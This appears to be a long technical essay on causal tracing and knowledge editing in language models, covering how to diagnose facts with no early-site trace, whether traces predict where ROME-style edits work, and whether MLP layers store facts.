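This evidence rests on published traces of the early site in fairly small models. The largest is GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters. Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral have more parameters in total, but their traces cover only the last token of the prompt.

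Choe and colleagues found the early site in models as small as GPT-2 Small and as large as Qwen 2.5 14B, so size doesn't seem to determine whether it appears within this range. Larger left-to-right text models may well have it too, but that is an extrapolation. Extrapolating is less secure for mixture-of-experts models, because none of these studies traced the early site in one, and for speech models, because the evidence comes from only one model.

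## How can the explanations be told apart for a single fact?

If tracing a single fact reveals no early site, a researcher can rule out some of the possible explanations with follow-up experiments, because the explanations predict different results. The steps below run roughly from least to most effort.

| Step | What it tests for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check the clean-run probability and the total effect | An unlikely answer, or noise that leaves the answer intact | Established |
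| 2. Retrace with stronger noise and a swapped subject, scored in logits | Settings that hide an effect | Established for averages |
| 3. Try paraphrases | A guess, or an unusual wording | Established |
| 4. Try an invented name of the same kind | An answer that comes from a cue | Inferred |
| 5. Inspect every subject token | A displaced peak | Established |
| 6. Restore several layers or tokens together | Information split between states | Established for layers, inferred for pairs of tokens |
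| 7. Run removal tests at the same sites | States that the model needs but that can't restore the answer alone | Established for averages |

"Established" means researchers already use the step in studies of factual recall. "Inferred" means the step follows from the logic of the method, but nobody appears to have validated it. Researchers have used the steps marked "established for averages" on many facts at once, so applying them to one flat trace goes beyond that use. No published study appears to have applied the whole sequence to a single flat trace.

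### Checking the measurement

Step 1 needs only one clean run and a few corrupted runs. If the total effect is small, the researcher should first increase the noise to check whether it was too weak or the prompt gives the answer away.

When the total effect is large but the trace is flat, the noise added to the subject or the use of probability as the score may have hidden a peak. Repeating the trace with a different subject swapped in instead of noise, and with logits as the score instead of probability, can show whether this happened.

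It helps to decide in advance what counts as a peak. Zhang and Nanda counted an attention head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. Even if the effects in a grid of 336 states were random and normally distributed, about eight would be that far above the mean. The researcher should therefore repeat the trace with new noise and keep only the states that pass the threshold both times.

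A scattered map from a gradient-based method is poor evidence that a fact is distributed. Meng and colleagues compared causal tracing with integrated gradients, which estimates the importance of a state from how sensitive the output is to changes in it. The facts they used had a clear early site, but the gradient maps were scattered and did not highlight the last subject token or the middle MLP layers.

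### Checking that the model recalls the fact

If the model gives the same answer to several paraphrases, it's less likely to be guessing. The researcher can then run causal tracing on the paraphrases that produce the right answer, as *KnowledgeDebugger* does. If most of them show a clear effect at an early site, the flat trace is specific to the original wording rather than to the fact.

Adding unrelated text before the prompt gives more versions of it without changing the question. When preparing to edit a fact, Meng and colleagues similarly put 50 short random texts in front of the subject and averaged the resulting internal vectors, because the preceding words affect the subject's vector. Using such texts to check a flat trace is an inference from their method.

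The invented name needs some care, because the cue may be in the name or in the rest of the prompt. Lu and colleagues give the example "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", where the answer is "Virginia". A researcher could try one invented road that keeps the word "Virginia" and another that drops it. If the model still answers "Virginia" without that word, the rest of the prompt is enough to produce the answer. If it does so only with the word, the name contains the cue.

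Saynova and colleagues used invented subjects to build their group of heuristic answers, not to diagnose individual traces. As with the PRISM filters, if the model gives the same answer for an invented subject, the cue is enough to produce it, but the model may still have memorised the fact. Several invented names are better than one, since the model may react oddly to a particular string of tokens.

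### Restoring several states together

If the original trace covered the whole prompt, step 5 requires no new runs. The researcher looks for the state with the largest effect when restored, checking every subject token and the word just after the subject. If all the effects are weak, the next test is to restore several states at once.

Restoring several MLP or attention outputs together usually means restoring neighbouring layers at one token. For hidden states, restoring several tokens at the same layer is more useful, since a hidden state already includes what earlier layers added. A subject of four tokens has six pairs, so testing each pair at all 48 layers of GPT-2 XL gives 288 combinations. The researcher should measure the combination with the largest effect again with new noise.

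Restoring more states usually recovers more of the answer, whatever those states contain. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a study of how models that process images and text read bar charts, found higher recovery when it restored two or four neighbouring layers instead of one. It also found that, after a change to the chart's legend, restoring the states for the relevant bar recovered about as much as restoring those for a matched control bar, so there was little sign that the relevant bar's states were special.

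A similar control for facts would be to restore other pairs of subject tokens. Another would be to insert the same pair's states from a prompt about a different subject. If this also restores the correct answer, the effect isn't specific to the fact.

### Restorations that succeed trivially

Some restorations bring the answer back in every prompt:

- **All subject tokens at the input.** Only these vectors were noisy, so restoring them turns the corrupted run back into the clean run.
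- **The last prompt token after the last layer.** This is the extreme case of the late site, and it puts the clean output back.
- **Every token at any one layer.** All later computation depends on these states, so the output is again the clean one.

The normalised indirect effect is 100% in each case, even if the model was guessing. Restoring the whole subject at a low layer is almost as trivial, because the only remaining damage comes from information that has already passed from the noisy name to later tokens. This matters most for two-token names, where restoring a pair of tokens restores the whole subject.

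Restoring the whole subject is still useful as a benchmark. If the researcher does this at each layer separately, recovery starts at 100% and falls once the needed information has passed from the name to later tokens. The layer where recovery falls shows roughly when the information leaves the name, even if no single token has a peak. A pair of tokens is interesting if restoring it recovers almost as much as restoring the whole subject, while restoring other pairs doesn't.

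*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* makes this kind of comparison across layers. Restoring the subject's MLP outputs in layers 0 to 8 of LLaDA gave a recovery of 0.917, close to the 0.967 from restoring them in all layers. Restoring attention outputs gave a recovery of at most 0.389, even when every layer was restored.

Very early layers can also have large effects unrelated to the fact. Zhang and Nanda disregard the first three layers in their MLP plots for GPT-2 XL because the first MLP layer strongly affects the output in GPT-2 models whatever the task.

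### Removal tests and cutting attention

The simplest removal test is to damage the same tokens one at a time in a clean run. If the model still gives the answer, a copy or a backup component may be responsible.

Cutting attention is a more selective removal test. For each token, the model normally computes an attention score for every earlier token and converts it into a weight. The researcher sets the last prompt token's scores for the subject tokens to minus infinity, which makes those weights zero. The hidden states at the subject stay intact, but no information passes directly from them to the last token at that layer.

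The best-validated use of this test on factual recall is by Geva and colleagues, who cut nine layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five at a time in GPT-J, on about 1,200 facts per model.

Geva and colleagues found a drop of up to 60% when they cut attention to the subject. Part of that drop came from blocking the first token of the text, which acts as an attention sink. When they left attention to that token intact, the largest drop was 40%. If a prompt starts with the subject, a researcher should therefore leave attention to the first token intact or put some text before the subject.

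A follow-up experiment in GPT-2 XL cut attention to all but one of the subject tokens. The prediction usually stayed intact when the spared token was the last one. When it was the first or second-to-last token instead, the answer's probability typically fell by 50% to 100%. This supports the usual location of the early site without relying on noise or restoration.

The same test could help explain why a fact has a flat trace. If sparing the last subject token preserves the answer, the information probably leaves the name at the usual place, and something in the restoration test hid it. If the model needs two tokens, sparing either one alone should not preserve the answer.

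Information can bypass a cut through other layers or another token, so Geva and colleagues cut ranges of layers. Their main pattern held for ranges of 1 to 21 layers, except that cutting attention to the relation's words at a single layer had no significant effect in GPT-2 XL. A null result from a cut at one layer is therefore weak evidence.

A researcher can also remove components cumulatively. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) measured how many removals it took to cause 80% damage to factual recall, using facts that the compared models shared. It took 50 removals in Pythia-1.4B but only one in Qwen2.5-1.5B, that of an attention head. The same count for a single fact would show how much the answer depends on a few components. The researcher would also need to try the same removals on unrelated prompts, because the model may need a head like this for almost any text.

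### Automated circuit discovery

If these tests don't distinguish the explanations, an algorithm can search for the connections that the answer depends on. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, a widely used algorithm for this. Yao and colleagues used it to find their circuits for factual recall by removing one connection at a time.

In a test on the name-completion task in GPT-2 small, ACDC found nine attention heads that were enough to complete the task. All nine belonged to a circuit of 26 heads that researchers had already identified, so the algorithm missed the other 17.

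Yao and colleagues compared their factual circuits with random circuits of the same size, none of which placed the correct answer in the top ten. On facts that hadn't been used to build the circuits, the discovered circuits succeeded 47% of the time on average, compared with 44% for the whole model. For the countries of landmarks, the circuits succeeded 36% of the time and the model 16%. Yao and colleagues suggest that other components in the full model interfere, but a circuit that outperforms the model isn't an accurate account of what the model does with those facts.

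Most circuits of this kind describe a group of facts. *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025), for example, used 300 examples for each type of knowledge and each level of frequency in the training data. A fact with an unusual trace could easily be an exception to its group's circuit.

*Query Circuits* (2025) builds a circuit for a single prompt, using questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. It tests whether the circuit works alone and whether the rest of the model works without it. If neither works, the circuit contains some but not all of the necessary connections.

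Algorithms based on activation patching can miss essential components. *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (2024) reports that the circuits these algorithms find often perform near chance on their own, while the rest of the model still performs adequately without them.

Choosing between candidate circuits is difficult too. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of circuits of equal size and scored them by how closely their outputs matched the full model's. In 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the discovery method, the higher-scoring circuit did worse on new examples. Automated discovery can suggest combinations of states to restore or remove, but its output doesn't establish why tracing found no localised effect.

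### What each explanation predicts

The table applies to traces of hidden states. It extends Heimersheim and Nanda's analysis of logic gates to the other explanations, so most of its entries are inferences rather than experimental results. Explanations with the same letter predict the same results.

| Explanation | Total effect | Invented name | Best single state | Several subject tokens at one middle layer | Attention cut to one subject token |
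|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise too weak | Small, but grows with more noise | Answer lost | Strong with more noise | Strong with more noise | Answer lost at the usual token |
| Wording supplies the answer | Small at any noise level | Answer stays | Weak | Weak | Answer stays |
| Cue word in the name (a) | Large | Answer stays if the name keeps that word | Strong at that word | Strong if they include that word | Answer lost at that word |
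| Fact retrieved at an early word (a) | Large | Answer stays if the name keeps that word | Strong at that word | Strong if they include that word | Answer lost at that word |
| Parts of the fact at several tokens, all needed (b) | Large | Answer lost | Weak | Strong if they include every part | Answer lost at any of them |
| Parts of the name at several tokens, with the lookup later in the prompt (b) | Large | Answer lost | Weak | Strong if they include every part | Answer lost at any of them |
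| Three tokens, any two enough | Large | Answer lost | Weak | Strong for any two | Answer stays |
| Full copies at several tokens | Large | Answer lost | Strong at each | Strong | Answer stays |
| One token read at two depths | Large | Answer lost | Weak | Weak | Answer lost at that token |

The row for a cue word is the least certain. It fits the trace for Madame de Montesson, but the average trace for heuristic answers in PRISM had no decisive position. The predictions in the last column could also be wrong if backup components preserve an answer that the model is expected to lose.

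### A hypothetical example

All the figures in this example are invented. A prompt has a four-token subject, and the researcher measures these probabilities for the correct answer:

| Run | Probability |
|---|---|
| Clean | 0.42 |
| Corrupted | 0.05 |
| Best single state outside the late site | 0.09 |
| Invented name with the same apparent origin | 0.04 |
| Two subject tokens restored together at a middle layer | 0.36 |

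The model also gives the same answer to every paraphrase. The normalised effects are:

Total effect = 0.42 − 0.05 = 0.37

Best single state = (0.09 − 0.05) ÷ 0.37 ≈ 11%

Two tokens together = (0.36 − 0.05) ÷ 0.37 ≈ 84%

The noise worked, since it removed most of the answer's probability. The answer was stable across paraphrases, so it is unlikely to be a guess. With an invented name, the answer is about as improbable as in the corrupted run, so neither the wording nor the name's apparent origin is enough to produce it. A displaced peak or several full copies would have given a strong effect at a single token. The results also don't fit a model that reads one token at two depths, because restoring states at one layer was enough.

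Scoring by probability doesn't explain the weak effects of single states. If we treat all the wrong answers as one competitor, raising the probability from 0.05 to 0.09 adds about 0.63 to the logit difference. Two separate increases of that size would raise the probability to only about 0.16, far below the 0.36 for both tokens together. The joint effect of the two tokens is therefore larger than the sum of their separate effects.

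Three explanations from the table remain: each token holds part of the fact, each token holds part of the name, or any two of three tokens are enough. Testing the other five pairs would help check the last explanation. If a third token can replace either member of the original pair, any two of the three are enough. If only the original pair works, the model probably needs both tokens, and cutting attention to either one should stop it from giving the answer.

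Restoring the second token may also help only because it removes misleading noise, a possibility the table doesn't cover. To test this, the researcher could restore the first token and replace the second token's state with an average over many subjects. If the model still recovers the answer, the second token didn't need to supply part of the fact.

Separating a split fact from a split name is harder. One option is to restore both tokens while holding the MLP outputs at all later tokens to their corrupted values, much as in the frozen-MLP experiment. If the answer returns, the lookup didn't depend on those MLP layers. If it doesn't return, the lookup may happen there, or those layers may only amplify an answer the model has already retrieved.

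## What does a missing trace imply for the claim that facts are stored in identifiable places?

Suppose a fact passes every check. The noise worked, the model has clearly memorised the fact, and still no single state at the subject brings the answer back. What this result counts against depends on what "stored in an identifiable place" means. The phrase can cover at least four claims:

- On average, recall peaks at the early site.
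- Every fact the model recalls has an early site.
- The MLP weights at the early site store the fact.
- The early site is the best place to edit the fact.

A missing trace counts most directly against the claim that every recalled fact has an early site, since one well-checked exception is enough to refute it. Meng and colleagues published several exceptions alongside their averages, so they presumably never held so strict a claim. The claim that facts show an early site on average allows for exceptions, and only a large number of them would threaten it.

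The claim about weights is harder to test. A flat trace removes one reason for thinking that the weights near the early site store this fact, but it doesn't rule this out. If "Windows" and "Player" each triggered part of a fact in the middle MLP layers, the trace could be flat even though the weights were in the expected layers. A displaced trace is evidence against the last subject token as the place of recall, but it supports the idea that recall happens at some identifiable place.

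A missing trace says very little about where to edit, because even a clear trace turns out to be a poor guide to that.

### Carrying a fact and storing it

A hidden state can carry information that the weights don't store. For example, given the prompt "The Brindle Tower is in Oslo. The Brindle Tower is in", where the tower is invented, the model can answer "Oslo" by copying it from the first sentence. If a researcher adds noise to "Oslo" and then restores a clean hidden state at that token, the answer should return. The trace would have a clear peak, although the weights contain no fact about the tower.

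The same problem arises with real facts, though less obviously. An MLP layer's output depends on its input as well as its weights, so restoring that output doesn't test the weights alone. The layer may have retrieved the fact from its weights or amplified information that attention brought in. The frozen-MLP experiment is better evidence of retrieval, but it doesn't show that a fact is stored in any one layer's weights.

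Researchers could also wrongly conclude from a peak at the subject that the whole fact is stored there, when part of it may be stored in the weights of attention heads that read from the subject.

To test the claim about weights, a researcher has to change the weights. Meng and colleagues did this with an editing method called ROME, which alters the second matrix of a single MLP layer. Call that matrix W, and call the vector it receives at the last subject token k. ROME adds the product of a column vector u and a row vector vᵀ, so the output becomes

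(W + uvᵀ)k = Wk + (v·k)u

ROME uses statistics about how the model represents many subjects to compute a v for which v·k is large for this subject and small for others. It computes u so that the added vector makes the model produce the new answer. The edit can therefore make the model output that the Space Needle is in Paris without changing its answers about most other subjects.

But the edit works by addition. The old output, Wk, is still there, and nothing in the formula requires it to have contained "Seattle".

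### Does the trace predict where an edit will work?

Hase and colleagues tested whether edits succeed where causal tracing locates a fact. They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly, traced each one, and edited it separately at nine different layers. They scored each edit by how far it raised the probability of a new, false answer:

rewrite score = (P after edit − P before edit) ÷ (1 − P before edit)

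A score of 1 means that the model became certain of the new answer.

ROME and its successor MEMIT edit GPT-J within layers 4 to 9, but the tracing effects for many of the 652 facts peaked outside that range, for example at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. The method probably exaggerates the scatter. Hase and colleagues used the largest MLP effect at any token, so some of the later peaks may belong to the late site. They also restored five neighbouring layers at a time, and this window covers fewer layers at either end of the network. With smaller windows, the peaks shifted towards the first and last layers.

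At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, edits were slightly less successful for facts with larger tracing effects at that layer (correlation −0.13). The correlation was close to zero at most other layers. The choice of edit layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the 94.7% is probably due to edits failing at the last layer. At the other layers, there was little variation left for tracing to explain. The result still holds on a harder measure. When Hase and colleagues scored the edits on paraphrases, the edit layer explained only 27.9% of the variance, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing raised the figure only to 30.3%.

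The sample is another possible weakness. A fact counted as known if the right answer appeared anywhere in the first 36 tokens that GPT-J generated, so the answer could be an unlikely next token. In a later experiment, Hase and colleagues dropped facts whose correct answer had a probability below 2%, which left 489 of the 652. The dropped facts, a quarter of the sample, had very little probability to lose, so their normalised effects must be unreliable. Errors of this kind weaken any correlation. But the relationship was no stronger in that experiment, or when the effects weren't normalised.

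Diffuse traces don't explain the result either. If most facts were spread across many layers, editing any one of those layers might change part of the fact. Hase and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on the 74 facts with the most concentrated traces, where at most three layers besides the peak reached half the peak's effect. Adding the tracing results raised the explained variance from 92.7% to 92.9%. They also replaced causal tracing with a removal test, which set MLP outputs at the subject to zero, and again found no useful relationship.

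### Making the edit more like the trace

Writing a false fact into a model is a different task from recovering a true one, so Hase and colleagues also tried editing tasks that were more like causal tracing. They used four editing methods: ROME, MEMIT, and ordinary fine-tuning of one layer or of five. The table uses their example prompt, "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in". The last column shows the largest increase in explained variance from tracing under any of the four methods.

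| Task | Goal of the edit | Largest gain from tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Make "Sweden" likely | 0.2 points |
| Tracing reversal | Make the model's answer to the noisy prompt likely | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" unlikely | 0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 1.1 points |
| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" likely when the subject is noisy | 3.2 points |

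Tracing helped most with fact forcing, which uses the same noisy input and target as a restored run. Even there, it added about 3 points with fine-tuning and less than 1 point with ROME or MEMIT. Forcing an answer from a noisy name also has little practical use.

More surprisingly, tracing was almost no help in predicting which layer would work for erasing a fact. If a trace identified the weights that hold a fact, those weights should be a good place to remove it.

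Hase and colleagues acknowledge that they used short English prompts and two fairly small models, and that other kinds of knowledge might behave differently. Within those limits, the study is strong evidence against using a single fact's trace to choose which layer to edit. It is weaker evidence about where the fact is stored, because an edit at one layer can succeed by overriding a fact stored at another.

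### Does a successful edit prove the location?

Researchers often support a claim about location by editing the proposed site and showing that the model's behaviour changes as expected. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) tests how strong this evidence is, using truthfulness instead of individual facts. It uses Alpaca-7B, a version of Meta's Llama, and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions.

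An earlier method, ITI, picks 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads by checking how well a simple classifier can tell true answers from false ones using each head's output. It then adds a fixed vector to the output of those heads. This kind of edit worked much better on the selected heads than on randomly chosen ones, which looks like good evidence that the selected heads have a special role in truthfulness.

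But the vector came from the same data used to pick the heads, which could have biased the comparison towards them. The researchers therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. Editing the selected heads now worked about as well as fine-tuning across all the heads, and editing 16 random heads often worked just as well. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five matched the full fine-tuning, and none of those five had stood out in the classifier test.

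The heads picked by ITI kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, so they may be special in some narrower sense. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* concludes that a successful edit alone provides little or no evidence of location. Evidence of location also requires showing that comparable edits fail elsewhere.

The study didn't use causal tracing, edit MLP layers or change individual facts, so it doesn't show that random sites would work equally well for editing facts. But by the same standard, ROME's success at layer 6 can't show that GPT-J stores the fact there, because the edit scores above 96% at nearly every tested layer.

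### When averages do point to good edits

Some newer studies find a better match between tracing and editing, mostly by comparing averages over many facts. In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), edits worked better at the layers and words with larger average tracing effects. For text input, edits worked better when anchored at the last word of the subject than at the first. For speech, the first word worked better and also had the larger tracing effect.

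*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* found that how closely tracing effects match edit success depends on the model. Across layers, the two correlated at 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits kept working in layers beyond those with the strongest traces.

*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared ways of choosing which layers to edit in Gemma3, an open model from Google. Choosing them by causal tracing instead of taking the last three raised the share of successful edits from 94.8% to 95.2%. The largest gain was on one of the two generalisation measures, which rose from 70.9 to 75.0, but one of the two measures of unwanted side effects got worse.

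These results don't contradict those of Hase and colleagues. An average trace can identify a region where edits tend to work, but differences between individual traces barely help predict which facts will be easy to edit there. A missing trace for one fact is therefore almost no evidence about how easy that fact will be to edit in that region.

### Do MLP layers store knowledge at all?

A more basic objection is that MLP layers don't store facts. It is aimed mainly at the knowledge neuron thesis, which holds that models recall facts from MLP weights much like looking up entries in a table. Damai Dai and colleagues gave the thesis its name in 2022, when they argued that a fact can be traced to two to five neurons. They used a gradient-based method and found these neurons mostly in the top layers of BERT. Meng and colleagues instead placed recall in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL. Because the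 two studies used different models and methods, their results don't strictly conflict, but they don't confirm each other's locations either.

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu and colleagues argue that MLP layers hold "token expression patterns", which are regularities in which words tend to go together. They don't think these patterns amount to knowledge.

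They first applied Dai's method to grammar. In BERT, it linked one neuron to "this" and "that", and another to "these" and "those". Switching off the plural neuron made plural words such as "several" and "both" less likely, even though the search hadn't included them. It also affected "scattered", which isn't grammatically plural but often comes before plural nouns. So the neuron seems to track which words occur together, which only approximately matches the grammatical rule. Switching off these neurons changed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between the right and wrong word, so most of the decision must depend on other parts of the model.

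They then tested whether ROME's edits behave like changes to a fact. ROME nearly always changed the answer to the edited prompt, with success rates above 96%. The results were much worse on two further tests:

- **Synonyms.** After an edit, GPT-2 XL recommended seeing a lawyer for a "toothache" but still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain".
- **Symmetry.** After an edit, the model said that the capital of Canada is Rome, but it still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy".

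Niu and colleagues conclude that ROME changes an association between particular words. This is a fair description of the edits, but it is less clear that it describes what the model had stored before them. ROME's added vector depends on v·k, and "tooth pain" produces a different k from "toothache", so the change may not carry over from one wording to the other. The test shows how narrowly ROME writes new information, whatever form the old information had.

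The symmetry test is also demanding. An edited model could give Rome as the capital of Canada and still name Italy first when asked which country has Rome as its capital, since the edit did not target Italy. A model that stores "Canada, capital, Ottawa" separately from "Ottawa, capital of, Canada" may also store each in an identifiable place. Failing the test is evidence against a single record that serves both directions, but not against facts being stored in identifiable places.

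The grammar result has a similar limit. If the same layers handle both grammar and facts, they aren't a dedicated store of facts, but the model may still keep facts there. Much of the disagreement is about whether such patterns count as knowledge, which a causal trace can't determine.

### Neurons that route information

Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, goes further and claims that so-called knowledge neurons route information rather than storing it. He identified 27 of the 3,072 neurons in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small that seem to regulate how strongly the layer changes a prediction. He calls these routing neurons.

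Balogh applied Dai's method to 20 factual prompts and took the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each. On average, 7.3 of them were among his 27 routing neurons, compared with about 0.2 expected by chance. Eight of the routing neurons were in the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts. A neuron that stored the location of Paris should not also be among the most important ones for the chemical symbol of gold.

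Balogh then switched off the top 20 neurons for each prompt. If they stored the fact, the right answer should have become less likely. Instead, it became more likely in 17 of the 20 prompts, and its probability rose by an average of 8 percentage points across all 20. Balogh argues that these neurons push the model towards common words such as "the", and that the fact reaches the last layer from elsewhere.

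The overlap with routing neurons is a good reason to distrust gradient scores as evidence of storage, since a neuron can strongly influence many answers without storing any of them. Balogh acknowledges that comparing the overlap with chance makes it look more striking than it is, because the method selects influential neurons and routing neurons are influential.

The study has little bearing on the early site. Its main finding concerns one layer of one small model, and that layer comes after the middle layers where Meng and colleagues place recall. Balogh found no comparable set of routing neurons in any of the other 11 layers. He also accepts earlier evidence that middle MLP layers promote correct answers, and argues that the last layer serves a different function because the prediction is nearly complete by then.

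### The case for localisation

The early site is clearest for facts that the model has probably memorised, as we would expect if it is involved in recall. If the average peak came only from cues in the prompt or from a quirk of the method, looking only at facts the model recalls exactly should have weakened it. This supports the claim about averages and gives some support to the idea that middle MLP layers take part in recall.

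Saynova and colleagues also defend causal tracing against the editing results. They argue, much as Hase and colleagues do, that a poor match with edit success doesn't make tracing inaccurate, because the two methods measure different things. Causal tracing measures where a model's hidden states carry the fact during a run, while an editing experiment measures where changing the weights will alter the answer.

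This is a reasonable reply, but if failed predictions about editing don't count against a location, successful edits don't count in its favour. Meng and colleagues used ROME's success as a second line of evidence for the storage hypothesis, so a defender who separates the two questions has to give up most of that support. Some of it remains, because ROME works better on average at the last subject token than at other tokens, a comparison between sites that a single successful edit doesn't provide.

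One version of the storage hypothesis predicts the weak relationship between tracing results and editing success. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store a given fact equally well. If so, an edit should work throughout the middle layers, including those that don't hold the original fact, and a trace wouldn't show which layer is best to edit. Hase and colleagues similarly suggest that many layers could store a fact but only some do.

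The data are consistent with the conjecture but don't strongly support it. Edits also worked in layers 1 and 21 of GPT-J's 28 layers, well outside the middle. The independent evidence that layers are interchangeable is disputed too. Meng and colleagues cite layer-reordering experiments by Sumu Zhao and colleagues in support of it, while Hase and colleagues cite the same experiments as evidence that arbitrary swaps do great damage. Both could be right if a model tolerates swaps between nearby layers but not between distant ones.

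If layers were interchangeable, each fact would still be stored in a particular place, but that place would be an accident of training and would reveal little about how the model works. A flat trace would still be a problem for this version of the claim, because a fact stored in any one middle layer at the last subject token should produce an early site of causal effect in the hidden states.

### Correcting a fact

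In GPT-J, facts with little or no tracing effect at layer 6 were about as easy to overwrite there as other facts, so a missing trace is no reason to think a fact can't be edited.

Choosing which layer to edit from the trace of a single prompt is risky. *KnowledgeDebugger* notes that ROME needs one layer, so if three wordings of a fact give three different layers, the trace doesn't settle which to edit. Many researchers average traces across prompts instead. *Moir* (2026), an editing method, uses causal tracing to choose a block of six neighbouring layers for each model. The choice has to be repeated even for different versions of the same model, since the peak in Qwen3 moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* tests edits directly at different tokens and layers, which takes more work but measures how well edits work at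 each location.

The best layer to edit also depends on which side effects matter. Hase and colleagues tested whether changing one fact about a subject damaged the model's general knowledge of it. They had the original model continue "[subject] is a" five times, then measured how much less likely those descriptions became after the edit. Edits to later layers generally scored better on this test, although most of the other measures favored earlier layers.

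### Removing a fact

Removing a fact is harder to verify than correcting an answer, which we can check by asking the model again. An edit meant to remove private or dangerous information has to eliminate the old fact, but one that works by addition may change the answer and still leave the old fact in the model.

Suppose, with invented figures, that "Ottawa" has a logit of 8 after "The capital of Canada is", and "Rome" has a logit of 1. An edit adds 12 to the logit for "Rome", raising it to 13, so the model answers "Rome". In another prompt, the vector for Canada matches the edit less closely, and the edit adds only 30% as much. "Rome" then has a logit of 4.6, and the model answers "Ottawa" again, because the edit never removed the original fact.

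The toothache example seems to be a case of this, since a small change of wording made the model mention the dentist again. Deleting neurons can have the same weakness. When Chen and colleagues deleted the neurons for one wording of a fact in Llama 3 8B, the model could often still answer correctly when the question was worded differently.

Edits also often fail to reach a fact's consequences. Niu and colleagues cite a 2023 evaluation by Yunzhi Yao and colleagues that tested for this. For example, if an edit changes Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to Harvard, the model should also say that he studied in Boston, not Dublin. If it still answers "Dublin", it has kept part of the old fact. Edits passed this kind of test about 50% of the time, compared with about 90% for simple rewordings.

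A serious test of removal would therefore cover synonyms, reversed questions and consequences of the fact as well as paraphrases. It would also include converting the middle layers' hidden states into words. If the old answer still ranks highly there, the edit has probably overridden the fact at a later stage. The fact-erasure score can't rule this out, because it only measures whether the old answer has a low probability in one prompt.

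A flat trace doesn't mean that a fact will be especially hard to remove. If the model needs several parts together to recall the fact, destroying any one of them should be enough. Redundant facts are harder to remove because every copy has to go, but they should have clear traces. The exception is a fact that the model can recall from any two of three parts, because an editor couldn't tell from the trace or a single removal that the fact is still there.
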